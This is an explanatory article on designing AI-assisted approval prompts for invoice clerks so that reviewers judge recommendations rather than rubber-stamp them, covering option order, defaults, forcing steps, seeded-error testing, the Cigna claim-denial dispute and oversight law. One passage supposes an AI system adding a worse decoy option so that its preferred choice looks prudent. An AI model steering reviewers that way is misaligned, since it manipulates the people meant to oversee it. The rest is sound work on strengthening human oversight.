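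Most of the radiologists followed the first entry when it was wrong. An advantage of a few points is too small to explain this, but the list was ranked, so putting an entry first also recommended it.

### By likelihood, in a fixed order or at random

Suppose a clerk scans 200 invoices that charge the new price and clicks whichever payment option is listed first. Full payment is right for 140 of the invoices and partial payment for the other 60. The AI system lists the right option first for 90% of each group. A needless query to the supplier costs €50.

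| Order of the two payments | Overpayments | Needless queries | Total cost if an overpayment costs €1,200 | Total cost if it costs €30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely first | 6 | 14 | €7,900 | €880 |
| Partial payment always first | 0 | 140 | €7,000 | €7,000 |
| Random | 30 | 70 | €39,500 | €4,400 |

Ranking by likelihood produces by far the fewest errors, 20 out of 200. But when an overpayment costs more than about €1,050, it's cheaper to always put the partial payment first, because the company can easily pay the rest later. Random order gives every option the same chance of coming first, which makes it useful in experiments. But it doesn't make clerks read the options, and if they only scan them, their answers are left to chance.

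The table leaves out what clerks learn. If the top option is nearly always right, they will come to trust the top position, and removing the word "Recommended" will then change little. A fixed order lets them find each option faster, but they may start clicking by habit. Whatever the order, the exit should stay at the bottom so that clerks can find it easily.

### Defaults and the word "Recommended"

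A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), 42% of people agreed to become organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. When they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change.

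Defaults work partly because accepting them takes no effort and partly because people read them as advice. A preselected option that reviewers can approve by pressing Enter influences them in both ways. A "Recommended" label works only as advice, provided that every option takes the same number of clicks. Designers who want a label should therefore still leave every option unselected.

Advice strongly influences people even when following it saves them no effort. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and online workers decisions about teaching. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on the same questions.

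### How a weak option helps its neighbour

A designer can also favour an option by accident, by adding a similar but less attractive one. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%. Researchers call this the attraction effect. Luce's model can't explain it, because in that model an extra option can only take choices away from the others.

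An AI system could likewise make one option in the invoice prompt look better by adding a worse one. If it added "Pay in full and waive any later query", nobody would have a reason to choose that over "Pay in full", but "Pay in full" would look prudent beside it. The compromise effect is similar. An option becomes more attractive when a more extreme one puts it in the middle of the range. Adding "Reject the invoice" would make paying the undisputed part look moderate, whether or not it was the right choice.

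Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found that the attraction effect depends heavily on describing options with numbers and mostly disappears when people see or taste the products. A prompt full of euro amounts is the kind of display in which it occurs. The remedy is to delete any option that is worse than another on the list in every respect.

### When a mark is worth its pull

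In most cases, whether to show or hide the recommendation depends on how often the system is right for this kind of question and how often reviewers are right when they see the same facts without the recommendation. Suppose the system is right on 98% of cost-centre questions and clerks alone are right on 90%. Hiding the recommendation could then lead to up to 80 more wrong answers per 1,000. Underreliance rose for the same reason in the house-price experiment.

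Now suppose clerks who see both dates pick the right payment 97% of the time and the system only 90%. A clerk who always followed the mark would then pick the right payment 70 fewer times per 1,000. A mark could still help if clerks used it only as a prompt to look again, but the results on wrong advice give little reason to count on that.

Marking a recommendation also lets the clerk check only whether anything is wrong with the system's choice, rather than work out which payment is right. Choosing any other option then becomes a way of rejecting the recommendation. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through cases with language models. The clinicians tended to scan the output for a single cue that confirmed their view and then move on. If a company only wants confirmation, a yes-or-no prompt with the deciding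 fact above it is shorter and shows more accurately what the reviewer did.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing functions can delay the advice until the reviewer has had a chance to think. In the standard experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals. For each meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The AI was simulated and set to be right 75% of the time, so the experiment is now partly out of date.

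Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once. Others met one of three forcing steps. They had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or wait 30 seconds while the screen said that the AI was processing the image, or click a button if they wanted the suggestion. The results for choosing the ingredient were:

| Help | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right on all questions |
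|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | (no AI) | 42% |
| Advice at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Advice after a forcing step | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing steps clearly reduced overreliance, but people given these steps still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another. Telling people how confident the AI was when it was unsure also made no significant difference.

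Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have lost most of what they gained on the AI's errors by doing worse when it was right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of people who saw its advice at once were also right, compared with 67% of those who met a forcing step. At those rates, a forcing step adds 19 right answers per 100 cases where the AI is wrong and removes about five per 100 where it is right, so the gains and losses balance when the AI is right about 79% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but if the AI is right more often than that, a forcing step on every prompt would probably reduce the number of right answers.

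People rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex, and they handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. Both halves got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Only the half who enjoyed effort more also got significantly better at the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, and that half liked the forcing steps less than ordinary advice. A company therefore can't assume that a step that helps clerks who enjoy mental effort will help the others.

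People who decide first can also still abandon a right answer when an AI suggests a wrong one. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people each answer 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had given alone. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers. AI-generated questions meant to make people reflect didn't significantly improve accuracy, but only 18 people tested that design.

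### Forcing steps with language models

Newer experiments support forcing steps less strongly. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4, compared seeing the AI's opinion from the start with seeing it only after making a diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who had the AI from the start scored 8.9% better (p = 0.026).

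The AI alone scored about as well as the physicians it helped, so holding it back delayed good advice. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the physician's answer still influenced the model. A company that wants two separate opinions should have its software store the system's choice before giving the system the clerk's answer.

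The wording of a forcing question may matter as much as its presence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, some with deliberate errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would change if a step were different, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question reduces overreliance. After adjustment for individual differences, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions.

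Forcing people to take extra steps may also make automation bias worse, according to *Who Does What?* (2026). It attributes this finding to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), which planted false statements in a language model's answers and tested three such steps, including making people read the source document first. Pacing the advice hasn't helped much either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicting incomes and reoffending saw a language model's analyses one at a time, all at once or not at all, with no significant difference in accuracy or overreliance.

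What people do during a delay may matter more than its length. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) studied 398 people who wrote an essay and then checked AI-written passages for errors. In one group, the AI would write text only after a participant had stated and supported a position. In another, it became available after the same length of time, whatever the participant had done. The first group finished the checking faster and found errors about as accurately. The second group was recruited later, so the two may have differed in other ways, and writing an essay is very different from processing an invoice. Still, a clerk can spend a 30-second wait reading email, but has to at least look at the options to pick a payment.

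### Asking for the reviewer's reasoning first

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), by Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, took this idea further with ExtendAI, an assistant that builds on a person's own reasoning. In the study, 21 people, most of them experienced investors, managed an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. They typed out what they planned to buy or sell and why, and ExtendAI used GPT-4o to return their text with comments inserted in bold. Everyone also used a second assistant, RecommendAI, which gave them specific trades when they pressed a button.

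People spent an average of 17.5 minutes on the task with ExtendAI, about half of it writing, and 8.6 minutes with RecommendAI. With RecommendAI, 45% of trades came directly from its suggestions, and with ExtendAI, 23% differed from the plan people had written. More people felt confident in their decisions with RecommendAI (86% vs. 67%), but fewer were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed (43% vs. 67%).

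Reicherts and colleagues describe the outcomes with ExtendAI as slightly better, mainly because people spread their money more evenly across countries. With 21 participants, this is weak evidence at most. People added an average of 3.0 countries with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI, but the figures varied too much between individuals for the difference to mean much, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The spread across industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI.

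The interviews are more useful to a designer. Eleven people preferred RecommendAI, which gives ready-made advice, and ten preferred ExtendAI. Some found typing a full rationale "just annoying", and others struggled to put their strategy into words. People whose plans were still half-formed gained most from the comments, while some with finished plans looked for sentences that confirmed them. A full rationale would be excessive for an invoice, but a clerk could type one line, such as "old order, new price", before seeing the system's choice. The system could then reply only if the line conflicted with the file.

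### What the delay costs

A manager may object that all of this wastes time and irritates good clerks, and would be right about delays on every prompt. If a clerk answers 120 prompts a day, a 30-second wait on each takes an hour, which costs €40 at a rate of €40 an hour. If only six of those prompts concern large or irreversible actions, waiting on just those takes three minutes and costs €2.

The benefits are also concentrated in those six a day, which add up to 120 over 20 working days. If the AI is wrong on six of the 120 and the rates from the meal experiment apply, the delay would stop the clerk from following about one wrong recommendation, saving €1,200. It would also lead to about six needless queries, costing €285, and take €40 of the clerk's time. The company would come out more than €800 ahead.

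Delaying the recommendation on the other 2,280 prompts would cost €760 in waiting time. If the AI is wrong on 2% of them and each error costs €30, the delay would save only about €220, and it would also cause needless queries. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest using forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Using delays sparingly also helps keep users' goodwill, since users who tire of prompts can switch to letting an agent act without asking.

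The company's software should pick these cases by the amount at stake and whether anyone can reverse the action, not by the system's confidence.

### The invoice prompt, arranged twice

Invoice 2307 is a routine case. It covers five valves, which the buyer ordered on 5 June but entered at the old price by mistake. The most the company can lose is €30, so the prompt puts the system's choice first and marks it:

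> **Over order**
> Invoice 2307 is €30 over the purchase order. It uses a price for orders placed from 1 June. The order is dated 5 June (open purchase order). How should we proceed?
>
> 1. **Pay in full (Recommended)**: This pays €230 and closes the invoice. It is wrong if the buyer ordered before 1 June.
> 2. **Pay undisputed part**: This pays €200 and queries the other €30. It is wrong if the buyer ordered on 1 June or later.
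> 3. **Something else is wrong**: For example, the goods may be damaged or the order may have changed. You can describe the problem in one line, and we will hold payment while the buyer checks.

For invoice 2291, with €1,200 at stake, the payment that is easier to put right comes first, and the clerk answers before seeing the system's choice:

> **Invoice exceeds purchase order**
> Invoice 2291 is €1,200 over the purchase order. It uses a price for orders placed from 1 June. The order is dated 20 May (open purchase order). How should we proceed? You will see the system's choice after you answer.
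>
> 1. **Pay the undisputed part**: This pays €8,000 and queries €1,200. It is wrong if the buyer ordered on 1 June or later.
> 2. **Pay in full**: This pays €9,200 and closes the invoice. It is wrong if the buyer ordered before 1 June.
> 3. **Something else is wrong**: For example, the goods may be damaged or the order may have changed. Describe the problem in one line. We will hold payment while the buyer checks.

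If the clerk and the system choose the same payment, it goes through without a second screen. If they choose different payments, asking the clerk to reconsider is risky, because people who chose the right answer often change it. Both payments include the €8,000, so the company can pay that immediately and ask the buyer about the €1,200.

The buyer should be able to handle these disagreements. If the clerk is wrong on 10% of these invoices and the system on 5%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14%. With six costly prompts a day, the buyer would get an average of less than one question a day. The clerk and the system would agree on the wrong payment in 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of cases. But if the order date on the screen is wrong, it will mislead both of them, and they will agree on the wrong payment more often than that.

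## Testing whether reviewers judge or merely approve

Suppose the company gives its clerks the new invoice prompts. A month later they answer faster, say they like the change, and accept 92% of the system's recommendations. The company still doesn't know whether they catch the system's errors. To find out, it needs cases where it already knows the recommendation is wrong.

### Agreement, satisfaction and trust

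The 92% could reflect careful checking or approval by habit, and asking reviewers for their opinion can point the wrong way. Buçinca and colleagues, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), had people judge whether meals in 24 pictures contained more than a certain percentage of fat. A simulated AI suggested an answer. It supported the answer either with a list of the ingredients it had recognised or with four pictures of meals it had classed as similar. The 65 people who saw explanations tried both kinds:

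| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Preferred by | 63% | 37% |
| Right when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

A company that chose based on trust and preference would pick the ingredient list and let more errors through. The sample was small, but the researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

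They also tried a proxy task, an easier exercise that researchers often use in place of the real one. People saw the explanation and predicted the AI's answer. This time 62% preferred the similar meals, and accuracy was 64% with either explanation. The proxy task therefore reversed the preference and failed to show the difference in performance. An article on AIhub, a site about AI research, describes another misleading proxy study. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions.

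Watching people use the prompt has a similar problem. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants think harder. A designer who sits beside five clerks and asks them to talk through an invoice will probably see more deliberation than the clerks normally give one.

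### Planting errors

A seeded error is a recommendation known to be wrong, placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that an employer treat a missed one as a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining.

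The company can seed errors in the invoice queue by copying settled invoices whose correct payment it knows and attaching a wrong recommendation to each. The copies should resemble mistakes the system makes. Some can recommend full payment while the screen shows both dates correctly. Others can show a misread date, which a clerk would discover only by opening the purchase order. A third group can leave the correct payment off the list, to test whether clerks use the exit. The company should report results for each group separately, because a clerk who is good at comparing two dates may never open a purchase order.

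It then needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of seeded errors that the clerk rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound recommendations that the clerk rejects. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, combines them into two measures:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and −1.28 for 10%. In spreadsheets, it is called NORM.S.INV.

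The theory assumes that every recommendation gives the clerk some impression of being wrong, and that this impression is stronger on average when the recommendation really is wrong. The distance between the average impressions for bad and good recommendations is called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and it measures how well the clerk can tell the two apart. A d′ of zero means the clerk can't tell them apart at all. The clerk rejects a recommendation when the impression passes some threshold, and c is how far that threshold is above the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means that the clerk leans towards accepting.

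Suppose a clerk using a prompt without reasons rejects 30 of 50 seeded errors and 20 of 200 sound recommendations. Then H is 0.60 and F is 0.10, so d′ = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and c = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51. The company adds a reason beside each option and repeats the test with new cases:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors rejected | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
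| Sound recommendations rejected | 20 of 200 (10%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |
| Right decisions to accept or reject | 210 of 250 (84%) | 210 of 250 (84%) |
| d′ (95% confidence interval) | 1.53 (1.11 to 1.96) | 1.44 (0.92 to 1.96) |
| c (95% confidence interval) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.73) | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.50) |

The reasons made the clerk much more likely to accept recommendations, but there is no sign that they made the clerk better at telling good recommendations from bad. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this change, because accuracy stayed the same.

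The table counts any rejection of a seeded error as a hit, so the company should also record whether the clerk then chose the right action.

### How certain the figures are

The intervals come from a standard approximation, in which n is the number of seeded errors, m the number of sound recommendations, and φ the height of the bell curve at the given point:

> variance of d′ = H(1 − H) / (n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (m × φ(z(F))²)

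For the prompt without reasons, this gives 0.032 + 0.015 = 0.047. The standard error is the square root of that sum, 0.22. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of d′. The standard error of c is half that of d′.

The rise in c is 0.73, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.06, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The change in d′ is much less certain. The estimate is a fall of 0.10, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.77 to a rise of 0.57. If the clerk went on rejecting 10% of sound recommendations, that range would mean catching anywhere from about 30% to about 80% of errors. The reasons could therefore have improved the clerk's discrimination or made it substantially worse. The company would need roughly 185 seeded errors and 740 sound recommendations with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.5 in d′.

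The approximation also treats every decision as independent. If ten clerks see the same five seeded errors, one unusually convincing error affects all ten results, so the true uncertainty is larger than the approximation gives. When a clerk catches every error or never rejects a sound recommendation, z is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total.

More basically, d′ assumes that the clerk's impressions vary equally for good and bad recommendations. If they don't, d′ can change when only the clerk's threshold has moved. A change in the threshold alone could then cause a small fall like the one in the example.

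Someone also has to audit the 200 "sound" recommendations before anyone calculates F. If the system is wrong on 2% of live cases, about four of the 200 contain real errors, and a clerk who catches them will appear to have refused valid invoices.

### When a clerk should lean towards accepting

A positive c isn't a fault in itself. If errors are rare and refusals are expensive, a sensible clerk gives the system the benefit of the doubt. On the same assumptions, the value of c that costs the company least is:

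> best c = ln [(share of sound cases × cost of a needless refusal) / (share of wrong cases × cost of a missed error)] / d′

With the earlier figures of 2% wrong recommendations, €1,200 for a missed error and €50 for a needless refusal, the fraction is (0.98 × 50) / (0.02 × 1,200), or 2.04. Its natural logarithm is 0.71, and dividing by 1.53 gives an ideal value of 0.47. The clerk was almost ideal without reasons, at 0.51, but accepted far too readily with them, at 1.24. Per 1,000 invoices, missed errors and needless refusals would cost €14,500 without reasons and about €18,000 with them.

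But if a missed error cost less than about €610, the prompt with reasons would be cheaper, because it prevents so many needless refusals. A company should work out what missed errors and needless refusals cost before deciding that a clerk who accepts more recommendations is a worse reviewer.

### What seeding costs

The clerk's time is the smallest cost. At 30 seconds each, 50 seeded errors take 25 minutes.

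If a clerk approves an invoice planted as a test, the company's software has to stop the payment, and a fault in that software would send out €9,200. A rejection can also cause problems, since a buyer who didn't know about the test might call the supplier about an invoice that was settled in March. Where a failed block could injure someone, reviewers should do the test on past cases instead of during live work.

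Seeding errors can also raise the share that reviewers catch, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In the example, 20% of the recommendations are wrong, against 2% in ordinary work. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A clerk who catches 60% of the errors in the test will probably catch a smaller share on a normal day. Seeding one error in every 50 prompts would be more realistic, though it would still roughly double the error rate. At 120 prompts a day, a clerk would take about 21 working days to see 50 seeded errors.

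Clerks who discover by accident that their employer has been planting mistakes may feel tricked and start to assume that every odd invoice is a test. The company should tell them beforehand that tests will occur, without saying when, and show them the result after each one. Announcing the tests will make some clerks more careful. That's welcome if the tests continue, but a company that tests for only one month shouldn't assume that clerks will keep catching as many mistakes afterwards.

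Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If clerks lose a bonus for missing a seeded error, their hits and false alarms may rise together, which lowers c without raising d′. Clerks may also learn what the seeded invoices look like and tell each other. Their d′ on seeded errors would then rise even though they caught no more real errors, so the company should also audit some of the payments they approved.

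### Real reasons, empty reasons and none

Seeded errors show whether clerks judge the recommendations, but not whether they use the reasons. To test that, the company can randomly assign each test invoice one of three versions of the option list. The first gives the real reasons, such as "Wrong if the buyer ordered before 1 June." The second replaces them with uninformative lines of about the same length, such as "Choose this to make the payment in full." The third has only labels. Everything above the list stays the same. Because the uninformative lines withhold information from clerks, this test should use settled invoices.

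If clerks catch more errors with the real lines than with empty lines or labels alone, the content is helping them. If clerks accept recommendations more often with both real and empty lines than with labels alone, they are probably responding to the presence of a reason without reading it.

If d′ is equally high in all three versions, the clerks are judging well from something other than the lines, probably the dates above the list, and the company can delete the lines. If d′ is equally low in all three, the clerks may be ignoring the whole prompt.

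Companies can easily conclude too much from similar results. Suppose clerks catch 15 of 50 seeded errors with real reasons and 17 of 50 with empty ones. The catch rate is four percentage points higher with empty reasons, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 22 points higher to 14 points lower. To show that the two rates are within ten points of each other, the company would need more than 400 seeded errors for each version. Few companies can manage that, so for most of them a similar result is a reason to investigate further.

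Empty reasons may also make clerks suspicious, since such reasons raised compliance in some experiments but lowered trust in others. A suspicious clerk will catch more seeded errors, which will make the real reasons look worse by comparison than they are.

### Comparing response time with reading time

Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies of reading speed in 2019 and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or 100 words in 25 seconds. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so 100 words take them between 20 and 34 seconds.

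The latest prompt for invoice 2291 has nearly 120 words, which take about 30 seconds to read. But experienced clerks have memorized the options and read only what changes. The three sentences that give the excess, the price and the order date have 27 words and take about seven seconds to read, while the two dates alone take about one second.

Response time is useful mainly for spotting reviews that were too quick. A clerk who answers in half a second hasn't compared the dates, but one who takes 40 seconds may have studied the purchase order or answered the phone, and the company can't tell which from the time alone. It should use the median time, because one lunch break can distort an average.

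A company can learn more from how response times change than from the times themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers take longer over more complex cases and ask for more information when the stakes rise. A clerk who spends four seconds on both a €30 excess and a €1,200 one, without opening the purchase order for either, is probably not distinguishing between them. They also suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. The company can use only the seeded errors to determine whether that comes from fading attention or growing skill.

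A minimum time before the button works would ruin this measurement, since every clerk would then take at least that long.

### Shuffling the options

People sometimes choose an option because it is listed first. A company can measure this by putting the two payments in random order on each test invoice, with no recommendation marked and the exit still at the bottom. If clerks choose by the facts, the payment they pick will be listed first about half the time.

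Suppose that in 200 answers the clerks pick whichever payment comes first 130 times, or 65% (95% confidence interval 58% to 72%). If some answers simply go to the top option and the rest depend on the case, the share s that follows position satisfies:

> s + ½ × (1 − s) = 0.65, so s = 0.30

About 30% of the answers would then not depend on the invoice. This estimate is rough because some clerks may favour the second option, which would cancel out part of the effect.

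Shuffling the options can exaggerate the problem when clerks are used to a fixed order. A clerk who has decided on the partial payment may click where that button was yesterday out of habit, whether or not the clerk read the dates. A few days of practice with shuffled lists should remove most of these mistakes.

Shuffling the options can also miss the problem completely. If the prompt labels one option "Recommended", a reviewer who always picks that option will show no position effect. That reviewer fails only when the recommendation is wrong, so shuffling can't replace seeded errors.

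### Denials signed in seconds

Approval data can leave it unclear whether reviewers judged a case or merely approved the recommendation, as a dispute over the American health insurer Cigna shows. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), which ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". An algorithm checks the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna accepts the procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial.

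Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared these cases.

At 238 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. Signing in batches makes the average harder to interpret, since a doctor could study one coverage policy and apply it to 50 similar claims. But each claim still has its own diagnosis, and 1.2 seconds leaves hardly any time to consider it.

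Cigna rejects this account. Cigna (2023) said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, accounts for denials of less than 1% of its claims, and happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also says it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to the process. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* (Becker's), the company said a physician individually reviews the claims that don't match and receives no more than 50 at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

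Part of this defence is reasonable. If the list is medically sound and the codes are correct, a doctor has little to add, and a quick signature may do no harm. But the signature offers little protection when the list or the code is wrong. ProPublica gives the example of Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

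The time per claim and the number of signatures don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Appeals would reveal only a few of the errors, since Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal. If Cigna had mixed some claims it should have paid into those awaiting denial, it would know how often its doctors caught them.

The report led a committee of the House of Representatives to investigate, according to HealthLeaders, and patients sued. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed their claims for denied benefits in spring 2025. He let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether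 care is necessary.

*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to recognise a class of 3 million people. Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request, under the schedule that both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs' claim that the doctors rubber-stamped the denials remains unproven.

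### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or banks use for credit scoring. It probably would not cover an ordinary invoice-matching system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, understand the system's limits and override it.

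These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets no threshold for adequate oversight, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Testing overseers' awareness of the bias is not enough, since a clerk can pass a quiz on it and still approve a wrong payment. A law article, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, says the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address the design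 and working conditions that cause the bias. A hospital or bank that rewards speed can undo the safeguards a provider puts on the screen, although the Act separately requires organisations using these systems to give overseers training, authority and support.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets out what reviewers must do in its guidance on AI and data protection. The guidance concerns decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people, for which UK law gives extra protection when no human is meaningfully involved. Reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely, weigh it alongside the other available information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the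 decisions as fully automated.

If reviewers must choose between two options that the system wrote, the review could fail this standard however carefully they read, because they have no authority to choose anything else. Even when reviewers can refuse the options, the organisation has to show that they assess the cases. The share of deliberately planted errors they caught is better evidence of this than a log of approvals.
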